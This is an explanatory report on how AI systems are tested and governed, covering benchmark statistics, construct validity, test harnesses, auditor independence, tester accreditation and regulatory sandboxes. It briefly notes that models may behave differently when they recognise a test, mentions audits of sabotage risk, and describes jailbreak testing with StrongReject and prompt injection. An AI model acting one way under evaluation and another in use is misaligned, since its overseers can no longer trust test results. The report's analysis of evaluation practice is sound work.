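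NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the paper, gives an example from two sets of tasks in the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. A group of language models averaged about 83% on both. On word problems about tables of data, the models' answers to any one question were fairly consistent, but some questions were much harder than others. On questions about whether an argument is logically valid, their answers were less consistent and the questions differed less in difficulty. Repeating questions would therefore do more to make the average score precise for the logic tasks, while adding new questions would do more for the table tasks.

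To separate these sources of variation, Keller and colleagues recommend generalized linear mixed models, a statistical method that other fields already use. A simple version looks like this:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − d

Here p is the chance of a correct answer, a is the model's ability and d is the question's difficulty. A model with ability 3 has an 88% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 1 and a 27% chance for one of difficulty 4. The statistical software estimates abilities and difficulties together from all the results, treating the questions as a sample from a larger population.

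The researchers tried this on 22 language models and three benchmarks. The method gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those from plain averaging, with narrower intervals. It requires more assumptions, such as how difficulty is distributed, though testers can check some of them. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A buyer who ranked those models by benchmark score would be relying on a difference that might not hold for other questions.

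Most governance commitments concern the wider class of questions. A company promises customers safe answers to the questions they ask, not just to the 500 test questions, so it should compare its pass mark with the wider interval. The narrower interval lets companies report a more precise result from the same test, which gives them a reason to prefer it.

### Should standards contain numbers?

One argument for putting numerical thresholds in standards is that they give certainty. A developer who knows the pass mark can design for it, and a small company doesn't need a lawyer to guess what a court will consider "appropriate". Buyers can compare products that had to meet the same threshold. Paul and Nandy argue that numbers also expose judgments that people would otherwise make without stating them.

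However, numerical pass marks go out of date. Every model in COMPL-AI's 2024 tests would have cleared a pass mark of 0.95 for avoiding harmful content, so the mark would not have distinguished between them. The four-fifths rule has lasted 48 years partly because the guidelines let agencies depart from it. A pass mark can also discourage further improvement, since a developer who passes with 97% gets no further credit for reaching 99%.

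Developers can also game a fixed threshold. A chatbot with a true rate just under 97% has less than a 2% chance of scoring at least 493 out of 500 in a single test. If its developer runs 20 tests with fresh questions and reports only the best, the chance rises to about 29%. The developer hasn't falsified any result, and the published interval looks sound. Vague standards make gaming even easier, because a company with no fixed threshold can run one test and choose the pass mark afterwards.

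The medical example suggests that a standard should set the testing procedure and leave the threshold to depend on the use. A standard for customer service chatbots could specify the metric, the minimum sample size, the number of attempts and which end of the interval has to meet the threshold. The company would publish its threshold before testing, and a bank's chatbot could have a stricter one than a cinema's. Results would be somewhat less comparable, because two products that pass may have met different thresholds. This approach also works only if someone outside the company can reject a threshold that is too low. The FDA can do this, but nobody does it for a bank's default model.

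## Whether a score measures what was promised

A strict threshold achieves little if the score measures the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. External validity is the degree to which a test result holds in real use.

BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, has doubtful construct validity. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) give an example of a BBQ question: Maria and John often go to the gym together, so who is strong? The options are Maria, John and "not answerable", and "not answerable" is correct because the passage doesn't say. A model might answer "John" because it has absorbed a stereotype about men, or because it is poor at noticing when a passage lacks the answer. Higher accuracy on BBQ could therefore mean less bias or just better reasoning.

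The chatbot's score of 490 safe answers to 500 test questions could have a problem with external validity. If each question was a single, clearly written message and the graders judged every answer correctly, the score is a good measure of how safely the chatbot answers such messages. But a customer may write in fragments and reach the dangerous question only in the tenth message, after the chatbot has agreed to several harmless requests. The test provides little evidence of how the chatbot would respond then.

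### Criticised methods in official tools

An official tool can spread a poor measurement to every organisation that uses it. The World Privacy Forum's December 2023 review covered 18 governance tools and drew on government documents, academic papers and interviews with researchers. Seven of the tools mentioned, recommended or incorporated at least one of three methods that academics have criticised. One is the four-fifths rule, a US guideline for hiring that some tools apply outside hiring or in other countries. The other two, SHAP and LIME, estimate why a model gave a particular answer.

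The forum's definition of a governance tool is broad. It covers NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and a set of purchasing rules from Chile, as well as software such as AI Verify. Mentioning a criticised method was enough for a tool to count among the seven, and the forum relied on documents and interviews rather than tests of the tools. Andrews, in *Well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools*, describes more than a third of the tools as having "critical flaws", which is a stronger claim than the count supports. The count shows that criticised methods had spread widely, but not how often they had produced a wrong result.

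The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, publishes a catalogue of AI governance tools. The forum found at least 12 entries that mentioned or used the criticised methods, while Andrews puts the number at 15. Karine Perset, who leads the OECD's work on AI governance, told Andrews that the organisation knew of the concerns and agreed with them. She said it could not vet every tool, did not endorse the ones it listed, and was working on a way for people to report problems. Even so, a company that finds a tool on an OECD website may well take the listing as a recommendation.

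Some of the criticised methods are still in use. AI Verify offers Shapley values, the basis of SHAP, as one of its three explanation methods. Kate Kaye, one of the review's two authors, also said in *How To Assess AI Governance Tools* (Hendrix, 2024) that AI Verify had incorporated IBM software with a "disparate impact remover" based on the four-fifths rule. However, the toolkit's current fairness test does not use the rule, since none of its eight metrics compares selection rates.

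Under Chile's 2022 purchasing requirements, the public body buying a system decides which fairness metrics are appropriate, though it is meant to work with the supplier. This stops a supplier from simply picking the metric on which its product does best.

### What SHAP and LIME do

SHAP divides the credit for a prediction among the features of a case. For the borrower in the earlier example, whose risk of default was 20 points above average, income accounted for 12 of those points and the loan amount for 8. The result depends on what the analyst counts as a separate feature. Suppose the data list both monthly and yearly income. Each can be calculated from the other, so the two share the credit. With three features, SHAP gives about 5.7 points to each income column and 8.7 to the loan amount. The borrower's estimated risk is still 40%, but the loan amount now looks like the main reason for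 it.

LIME explains a single prediction by making many slightly altered copies of the borrower's details, getting the model's prediction for each, and fitting a simple formula to the results. Copies that closely resemble the real borrower count most. If predicted risk rises steadily with debt among those copies, debt gets a large weight in the formula.

A simple formula can miss how a complicated model works. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk for anyone whose debts are below half their annual income and 40% for everyone else, and the borrower's debts are 30% of income. If LIME's copies range from 25% to 35%, they all get the same prediction, and LIME gives debt no weight. If the copies range up to 60%, debt looks important. Neither explanation shows the cut-off at half of income, which the borrower would most want to know. LIME also generates its copies at random, so a second run on the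 same borrower can give a different explanation.

People also misread these results. The World Privacy Forum cites a survey in which many data scientists who used SHAP-based tools could not accurately say what the values represented, and some trusted the tools because they were popular. Other researchers have shown that a company can manipulate explanations, for example to hide a feature it does not want to disclose.

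Both methods are still useful to developers. A chart that ranks race among the main features of a credit model gives them good reason to investigate, even if the exact numbers are unreliable. For high-stakes decisions, some researchers recommend a model simple enough to understand directly.

### What reviewers found in 445 benchmarks

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed the construct validity of language model benchmarks. They began with 46,114 papers published up to 2024 at six leading conferences. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model narrowed them to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers selected 445 that introduced a benchmark or substantially changed one, and answered a fixed set of questions about each.

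| What the reviewers looked for | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| A definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| A disputed definition, among papers that gave one | 47.8% |
| Evidence that the benchmark is valid | 53.4% |
| Complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Almost every paper had a weakness in at least one area. The percentages are approximate, because most papers had only one main reviewer. When two people reviewed the same 46 papers, they agreed moderately (0.52 on a scale similar to Cohen's kappa). The review also omits benchmarks that companies release without submitting them to a conference. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that a parallel review for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre found nine systemic problems with benchmarks, including poor construct validity and the risk of gaming.

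Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, to show that validity depends on the claim. They consider it generally valid as a measure of how well a model solves such problems, but less convincing as a measure of logical reasoning, because a model also needs reading comprehension and arithmetic to do well. Another of their examples is AIME, a maths exam that students sit without calculators. Its questions use numbers chosen to be easy to work with, so a model's score wouldn't predict how it handles larger ones.

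### Safety benchmarks that disagree

Two benchmarks that measure the same property should rank models in roughly the same order, while benchmarks of different properties should produce less similar rankings. Desai and colleagues applied this idea to 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 17 of capabilities and 39 of safety. They dropped eight benchmarks from the main analysis, four because the leading models scored about the same as average ones and four because the required answer format had distorted the rankings.

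Capability benchmarks with the same label usually ranked the models in a similar order, but safety benchmarks often did not. For bias, refusal of harmful requests and detection of unsafe content, the correlation between two such benchmarks was frequently close to zero or negative. A company's model could therefore do well on one test of "refusal" and badly on another.

Desai and colleagues also found that rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks. The difference in average correlation was 0.15, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.23. This supports the suspicion that the question about Maria and John tests reasoning. This finding matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies report when they release a commercial model.

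Models that did better on knowledge benchmarks tended to do worse on DecodingTrust-Fair, a test of income predictions much like COMPL-AI's. Desai and colleagues suggest that a model with more knowledge of income inequality may predict larger gaps between groups, which lowers its fairness score. In principle, a developer could raise the score by reducing that knowledge.

The way a benchmark grades answers also affects the rankings. Benchmarks graded by another language model tended to produce similar rankings, and sharing this method predicted that similarity better than sharing a subject did. These benchmarks may therefore partly measure how well a model's style suits the grader.

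Two benchmarks can disagree even when both are sound. A model might reliably refuse to help with weapons but not with fraud, so it could rank very differently on two refusal tests if one covers mostly weapons and the other mostly fraud. Some benchmarks do measure what their labels claim. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, as one would expect if the benchmarks measure caution. A company that says its model is "safe" should at least name the kind of safety it tested.

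### From a refusal rate to harm

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks. It reports that 81% test only for known risks in predetermined ways, 68% use single exchanges instead of conversations, and 79% rely mainly on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harm. Yu and colleagues classified the benchmarks by hand and advise readers to treat the counts as approximate.

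A pass rate leaves out how often people make dangerous requests. Yu and colleagues propose a simple correction:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests of that kind

They tried it on Claude 3 Haiku, an older model that refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful ones. In a large collection of real chats, about 5 requests in 10,000 concerned self-harm and 14 in 10,000 were hateful. The formula gives about 1.1 unrefused self-harm requests and 6.9 unrefused hateful requests per 100,000. A difference of less than 3 points in the refusal rate becomes a sixfold difference in frequency. (The paper's results for violence and sexual content don't follow from its formula, apparently because the researchers swapped two entries.)

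The correction treats every answer that isn't a refusal as unsafe, although a chatbot can give good advice to someone who mentions self-harm. It also doesn't account for severity. Halving a model's score for toxic language doesn't necessarily halve the harm to readers, since nobody has established how the two are related.

Yu and colleagues also tested how chatbots respond to American teenagers in crisis. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both responded inadequately in 12.5% of cases involving a suicide attempt. They estimated that the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol was about 14 times that from Claude Sonnet 5, mainly because they assumed that far more teenagers use ChatGPT. This is a rough estimate of exposure, not a count of teenagers harmed, but it shows why a regulator would want usage figures alongside test scores.

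### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple games without instructions. A model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and it scores higher if it needs fewer moves. The model can't see the game directly, so testers connect the two with a program called a harness, which also controls what the model remembers between moves.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how much the test harness affected GPT-5.6 Sol's score. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game again on every move. OpenAI built a harness that kept the reasoning and summarised long histories, as its own products do, and the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

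A later model, GPT-6 Astra, showed a similar gap. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, gives results for both kinds of setup in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The amount of reasoning testers allow also matters. At low effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% with the standard setup and 98.0% with the adapted one.

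ARC Prize now reports both scores because they measure different things. The standard setup gives every company's model the same plain interface, which makes comparisons fair. The adapted setup shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. OpenAI recommends the adapted setup because it is closer to how people use its products, though it also makes OpenAI's models look better.

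A company that uses those memory features should find the higher score more relevant, while one that connects the model to a basic interface may get results closer to the lower score. A regulator assessing whether a model could do something dangerous also needs the higher score, since an attacker can change the settings. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in November 2026, and also describes users' complaints about the model. A claim like that is incomplete without a description of the setup.

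### Equal accuracy, unequal reliability

An average score can fail to show how reliable a system will be in real work. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes a study of agents built on 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The researchers ran each task five times and varied the wording and the conditions. Their measure of reliability combined how consistent an agent's results were, how well it coped with changes, and how well it could predict its own failures. Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy on standard benchmarks rose steadily, but reliability improved only slightly. The researchers call the findings preliminary but consistent with field reports of a gap between agents' benchmark scores and their results in real use. Companies have since released stronger models.

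Two agents can each have an accuracy of 70% on 100 tasks, even if one fails on the same 30 tasks every time and the other fails on a different 30 each time. A company can give the first agent's 30 failed tasks to its staff, but it can't tell which of the second agent's results to check. An accuracy score also counts a wrong charge or refund, which can cost a customer money, the same as a badly formatted reply. On one customer service benchmark, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model.

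### Questions the model has seen before

Test questions can leak into a model's training data without anyone cheating, because people copy benchmark questions onto websites and developers collect web text in bulk. This is called contamination. Bean and colleagues report that models scored significantly lower on newly written questions similar to those in GSM8K, which suggests that memorization had raised the original scores. Contamination damages both kinds of validity, since a test of reasoning becomes partly a test of memory and the score no longer predicts how the model will do on new problems.

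Goodhart's law says that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it, and this can happen to a benchmark even when none of its questions leak into the training data. If developers keep the techniques that raise a benchmark's score and abandon the others, their models gradually become specialised in that benchmark. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so good behaviour during testing may not carry over to ordinary use.

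### What the official remedies fix

In January 2026 NIST released a draft guide called AI 800-2 for organisations that test language models and agents with automated benchmarks. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. Testers should document their settings and qualify their claims under the draft. A tester who followed it would have to describe the harness used to get a score of 100%, and readers could then judge whether that harness resembled their own.

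The guide is voluntary, and NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks can't meet every testing objective. The Princeton researchers welcomed the draft but objected that it concentrates on capability. The draft presents repeated trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, whereas they want testers to measure consistency for its own sake. They also recommend reporting the worst failures as well as the average.

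*Best Practice*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on NIST's draft and deals with construct validity more directly. The guide is for third-party testers who use existing benchmarks. It recommends that they define precisely what they want to measure, read some of the questions themselves, and explain why the benchmark suits the purpose. It also warns that automation can lead testers to favour whatever a computer can easily grade. When a language model grades the answers, testers should check a sample of its grades against human judgments.

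Testers often adjust prompts and settings to get the best performance from a model. If they do this on the questions used for the final score, the score will be too high. The network's guide therefore suggests dividing a benchmark into three separate parts: a handful of questions for exploration, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for the final test. But having fewer questions in the final test makes the score less precise. A benchmark of 500 questions might leave only 100 for the final test, and if the chatbot answered 98 of them safely, the 95% confidence interval would run from 93.0% to 99.4%. That is too wide to show that the chatbot meets a threshold of 97%.

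The guide doesn't cover agents, red teaming, studies of how much a model helps people with a task, or tests of how a model tends to behave. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so a tester could follow every step, report BBQ accuracy correctly and still pass the number to a company that advertises it as proof of fairness. NIST's draft partly fills that gap with its advice on qualifying claims.

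NIST's AI Technology Evaluation programme addresses contamination by testing models on secret data. It began in July 2026, and developers can volunteer their models. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, it starts with models that handle both images and text, in quantum science, genomics and public safety video. Researchers can contribute data from their own fields, and NIST will then test leading models on that data.

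Keeping a test secret doesn't ensure that it measures the right thing. If NIST kept a new version of BBQ secret, the test's accuracy score might still measure reasoning more than bias. NIST warns that results from the first small collection of tasks may not predict performance elsewhere, and that publishing the results doesn't amount to government approval.

Comparing benchmarks, as Desai and colleagues did, checks more directly what a score measures. Their study took about 1,050 hours of computing on advanced chips, but they have published the results for every model and question. The developer of a new bias test could run it on some of the same models and see whether it ranks them more like the bias benchmarks do or more like the reasoning benchmarks do. This takes relatively few resources, and a developer can do it before any company cites the test as evidence of fairness.

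## Who runs the tests and how the results are recorded

A valid bias test can still mislead a buyer if the developer ran it carelessly or published only the best of several attempts. A buyer who wasn't present for the test needs both a competent tester who is independent of the developer and a record that somebody else can check. Even an honest tester's one-page summary leaves a reader little to examine, and a detailed log is less reassuring if the developer decided what went into it.

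### Access, incentives and competence

A developer can test its own system, hire a third-party tester, apply to a certification body or let a government institute run the tests, but none of these options is best in every respect.

| Tester | Access | Incentives | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Complete | Wants to release the product | Knows the system best but may not notice its own mistakes |
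| Paid third-party tester | Whatever the contract allows | Wants the developer to hire it again | Varies, with no common qualification |
| Certification body | Policies, records and staff interviews | The company pays, but standards limit conflicts of interest | Trained to audit organisations more than models |
| Government institute | Sometimes includes unreleased models | Charges no fee, but depends on developers' cooperation and on politicians | Specialist staff, but few of them |

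A certification body checks whether an organisation conforms to a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, and a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets rules for the certifiers. Because ISO/IEC 42001 is about management, the certificate gives no error rate for any model.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reviews how outsiders assess the most capable AI models. As of December 2025, most testers had only black-box access, so they could send a model inputs and read its outputs, as any customer can. Very few had white-box access, which lets a tester study the model's internal workings. Developers and testers negotiated confidential contracts case by case, and developers could influence a test's timing, scope and publication. Developers also often changed their systems without letting testers repeat the work, so a report could soon be out of date.

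Qualified people are scarce too. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worked full-time on safety evaluations of these models. METR, one of the best-known testing organisations, had 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research had 15 to 20.

The paper proposes four levels of assurance to show how much an audit can support. At the lowest level, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mainly assesses one system. At the highest, which is not yet feasible, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. The paper counts METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first audits at the lowest level. In a related analysis, METR read an unredacted safety document and could then say publicly whether the redactions in the published version were reasonable.

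Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, so they have an interest in demand for audits. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) reports that British testing firms have also complained about poor access. It also gives the companies' reasons. They worry about trade secrets and security, and they may not know what information a tester needs.

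### When the tested company pays

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades a tester's independence by who controls the tester:

1. The developer reviews its own work.
2. A second team reviews it but reports to the same managers.
3. The developer pays a separate organisation.
4. Someone else appoints and pays the tester, who has enforceable rights of access.

Most outside audits of algorithms are at the third grade. A tester in that position can please its client without falsifying anything, by agreeing to leave out a difficult test, using the client's preferred benchmark or describing a failure as a "limitation". Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as a warning about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. The market for testing frontier models has only a few large clients. A non-profit that takes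 no fee faces similar pressure, because a developer that dislikes its findings can refuse it access to the next model.

In some industries, testing works even though the tested company pays for it. Manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories to test consumer products because many buyers avoid products without a trusted mark. A laboratory that approved dangerous products would damage the reputation that manufacturers pay it for. But this depends on buyers finding out when a laboratory has been too lenient. People may quickly notice that a kettle is faulty, but a rejected job applicant usually can't tell that a classifier was biased.

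Insurers could pay for audits instead, since they lose money when they underestimate a risk. Regulators could also run a common fund, or the industry could pay a levy. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, help fund them through industry fees and assign them to audits, so a developer couldn't choose a lenient auditor. The fees are voluntary, however, so a developer that expects a bad result might stay out. Brundage and colleagues favour more research into payment models but don't recommend one, because there is little evidence about how well the alternatives work.

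Financial independence also doesn't prevent two reviewers from making the same mistake. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* is partly about AI auditors, meaning AI systems that check other AI systems. If an auditor runs on the same underlying model as the system it checks, the two are likely to share blind spots. Let p_A be the chance that the developer misses a fault, p_B the chance that the auditor misses it, and ρ the correlation between the two misses. The chance that both miss it is

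p_A p_B + ρ √(p_A (1 − p_A) p_B (1 − p_B))

Suppose the developer's tests and the auditor's tests each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are unrelated, 1% of faults get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% do. With a correlation of 1, 10% do, so the auditor finds no faults that the developer missed. Human testers can have the same problem if they reuse the developer's test questions and grading method.

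The paper also argues that white-box access is not enough if nobody can vouch for the material the tester receives. A developer could, for example, hand over a safer version of the model than the one its customers use.

### Accrediting the testers

Buyers may struggle to recognise a good outside tester. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation gave this as the reason for its AI Tester Accreditation Programme, which the country's digital minister announced on 18 May 2026. According to EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026), the foundation said there was no clear definition of a qualified AI testing firm.

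According to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* page, the foundation checks each testing service a firm claims to offer against guidelines such as IMDA's starter kit for language-model applications. It also examines the firm's track record, finances and capacity. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months, after which the firm must apply again.

In October the foundation named the first five accredited firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, said accreditation recognises specific testing competencies and doesn't mean a firm can test every type of AI system, AsiaOne reports. The programme is for firms that test generative AI applications, so it would be little help to an employer who wants a shortlisting classifier tested.

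The foundation warns that accreditation does not guarantee that a tested system is safe. A test covers an agreed set of risks at one time, and later updates can change the system. The criteria the foundation published before the launch do not cover independence from clients, so a buyer can infer that an accredited firm is able to find a serious fault, but not that it would report one if its largest customer objected.

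Other accreditation schemes are narrower. *Testing the testers*, from Compare the Cloud, describes a scheme run by CREST, a cybersecurity non-profit, for firms that test the security of generative AI. The scheme's subjects include prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the AI reads.

The UK government decided in September 2025 that it was too early to accredit AI testing firms, because it considered the market too new and its services too varied for general requirements. It also rejected certifying testers' methods for now, because a certificate could imply agreement on best practice where none exists and could make firms slow to change their methods.

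The British government chose to start with the testers. It planned a consortium that would spend its first year on a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a list of the information testers need from clients. A professional register or certificate could follow, perhaps beginning with auditors. Singapore's programme avoids some of the objections raised in Britain by covering one kind of testing and requiring renewal every year, but the value of its accreditation depends on the quality of its guidelines, which are new.

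### Government institutes

Government institutes can get access that private testers rarely have. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* notes that CAISI already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, dating from August 2024, and had renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities.

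Under the agreements, the centre can test models before and after release, including in classified settings. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* states that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. Testing these versions matters because a model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may still be capable of it, and an attacker might find a way around the refusal.

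Outsiders can see very little of this work. By November 2026 the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials there.

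Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Others argue that closer ties could bring more influence and money to the centre, which receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not published it by September. Without the framework or the results, an outsider can't tell what a model had to do to satisfy the government.

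The UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and publishes more about its methods and findings than most government testers, according to Brundage and colleagues. It also gives away its main testing software. Its *Inspect* page describes components for writing prompts, giving a model tools, holding long exchanges and having another model grade the answers. A viewer displays the log of each evaluation, so anyone with the log can examine the individual results behind the average score. In June 2026 the institute released a playbook that explains more of how it tests frontier models.

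Open software lets other testers repeat an evaluation if they also have the questions, the settings and access to the same model. A public log can omit unsuccessful attempts. If everyone uses the same package, a mistake in its grading code could affect all their results.

The institutes also work together. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. The network dates from November 2024. In July 2025, every member except the US took part in a joint test of AI agents, according to Brundage and colleagues. Comparing results in joint tests can expose choices that a single institute might not notice it had made. Members met in San Diego in December 2025, and the network published a list of agreed practices and open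 questions in February 2026, followed by a guide to benchmark testing in July.

### Regulatory sandboxes and exit reports

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised programme in which a company develops or tests a product with guidance from a regulator. (Engineers also use "sandbox" to mean a contained computing environment.) The EU AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI regulatory sandbox by August 2027. Companies join voluntarily, and start-ups and other small firms can use the core services for free.

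*The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens in a regulatory sandbox. The national authority clarifies which rules apply and comments on the system's design and risk management. Some projects stop at legal advice, while others include technical tests. At the end, the authority issues an exit report, which the company can use in later audits. Taking part is separate from the formal assessment that a high-risk system must pass.

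A sandbox could give outsiders better evidence than a company's own tests, because a public authority watches the work and can demand particular tests. But authorities in different countries may use different tools and formats, which would make their results hard to combine. Researchers from Luxembourg built open-source software called the Configurator to address this. A user describes an AI system, chooses tests from a catalogue and decides who may see which results. The software then sets up an environment for the project and produces reports.

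Buscemi and colleagues derived 11 requirements from the Act, consultations with authorities and their own work as testers in a pilot project. The last column shows how far that pilot implemented each one.

| Requirement | Used in the pilot? |
|---|---|
| Adapt tests and metrics to each system | No |
| Combine results from outside tools | In part |
| Give officials, lawyers and engineers suitable views of the results | In part |
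| Make the core software open source | Not tested |
| Let others add tests without changing the core | No |
| Run on the company's own computers where data can't leave | No |
| Restrict access according to each person's role | No |
| Generate reports for different readers | In part |
| Keep a tamper-evident log | No |
| Store results in a shared data format | In part |
| Protect the system against cyberattack | Not reported |

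With the shared format, a fairness score and a completed checklist can go in the same report, along with details of the system and the test settings. The score and the checklist are still not equivalent, and results from two countries are not comparable if the countries tested different things.

A tamper-evident log makes later changes detectable. The software turns each entry into a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the entry. It then hashes these codes in pairs and repeats this until one code, the root hash, remains. Suppose a log holds four results and the authority keeps a copy of the root hash. If someone later changes the third result from "fail" to "pass", its hash changes, and so do the hash of its pair and the root hash, which no longer matches the authority's copy.

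The log protects test results from later changes only if the authority keeps its copy where the company can't alter it. It also protects results only after they are entered, so if a tester makes a mistake or enters only the best of several runs, the log will preserve a misleading record.

### What the Configurator's pilot tested

The researchers compared their design with six existing tools or types of document. They consider AI Verify the closest in purpose, but it has no documented way to import results from arbitrary outside tools. COMPL-AI has the closest link to the AI Act, but it uses a fixed set of benchmarks for language models. HELM also works within its own framework. Model cards, which are documents that describe a model, can't run tests or keep a tamper-evident log.

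The comparison is useful for finding gaps, but the researchers wrote the requirements, built a tool to meet them and rated it themselves. They also left out commercial products whose workings aren't public. A company that only wants to compare two language models might do better with HELM than with a system designed for several parties and a regulator.

In the pilot, an Italian start-up submitted an AI assistant that helps organisations write data protection impact assessments, which EU privacy law requires for some risky uses of personal data. EUSAIR, an EU-funded project, acted as the authority. The testers used StrongReject, a benchmark of attempts to make a model break its rules, and wrote a second test to measure how well the assistant completed assessments in different languages.

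The assistant failed a "non-trivial proportion" of the StrongReject attacks, but did better after the start-up added safeguards. This is a practical success, since the start-up fixed a weakness before releasing the product. However, the researchers don't give a figure for the improvement, and a better score on the same benchmark is limited evidence about attacks outside it. EUSAIR attached the Configurator's report to its official exit report.

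The testers ran both tests outside the Configurator and imported the results, so the pilot did not try out the Configurator's own test engine. It also did not try out the process in which a language model drafts a profile of the system to guide the choice of tests. In internal use, that model sometimes put a system in the wrong sector or overlooked affected groups, though users can correct the profile. The pilot generated no audit logs, so it did not show that the software could protect results from alteration. It did show that the software could combine two kinds of results in a regulator's report.

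The choice of tests is another weak point, because a company that helps choose them can make its system look good by leaving out the ones it would fail. The Configurator is designed to record the selection and include it in the report, so a reader may notice that a hiring system had no fairness test. The authority can also require a minimum set of tests. Buscemi and colleagues leave open whether the company, the tester or the authority should have the final say on which tests to run.

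### What readers can check in public reports

Most people will never see a sandbox's files, so they have to rely on what companies publish. A model card describes a model's purpose, performance and limits. *EvalCards* (2025) points out that the original model card template covers ethical considerations but has no dedicated structure for safety evaluations. A system card usually describes a released product, including its safeguards and pre-release tests. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards varied widely, often omitted details of methods and sometimes didn't name the outside testers.

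In 2025, the OECD launched a reporting framework for the G7's Hiroshima Process. Participating companies answer a common set of questions about how they apply the G7's voluntary code of conduct for advanced AI, including how they identify risks and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. The common questions make companies easier to compare, but the answers mostly describe the company's policies and practices, as the process checks in AI Verify do.

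| Record | What a reader can check | What a reader can't check from it |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | Which results the developer chose to publish | Whether it left out worse results |
| System card | Which risks and safeguards the company discusses | Whether the tests support its conclusions, if it omits the methods |
| Hiroshima Process report | What the company says it does, compared with other companies | Whether its staff actually do it |
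| Evaluation log, such as Inspect's | Individual questions, answers and grades | Whether other runs went unreported |
| Sandbox exit report | What the authority concluded, if the reader can obtain the report | How the system behaves after later changes |

Companies can also lose track of which test a document describes. At BNP Paribas, Quériaux and colleagues saw staff write release documents after an evaluation and then repeat or update the evaluation, so the two no longer matched. Their dashboard creates a model card with each run and records the code version and a hash of the contents. In a study, ten people took an average of 30 seconds to answer questions about a run with the dashboard and 56 seconds with the raw files. Everyone used the two methods in the same order, so practice could explain some of the difference.

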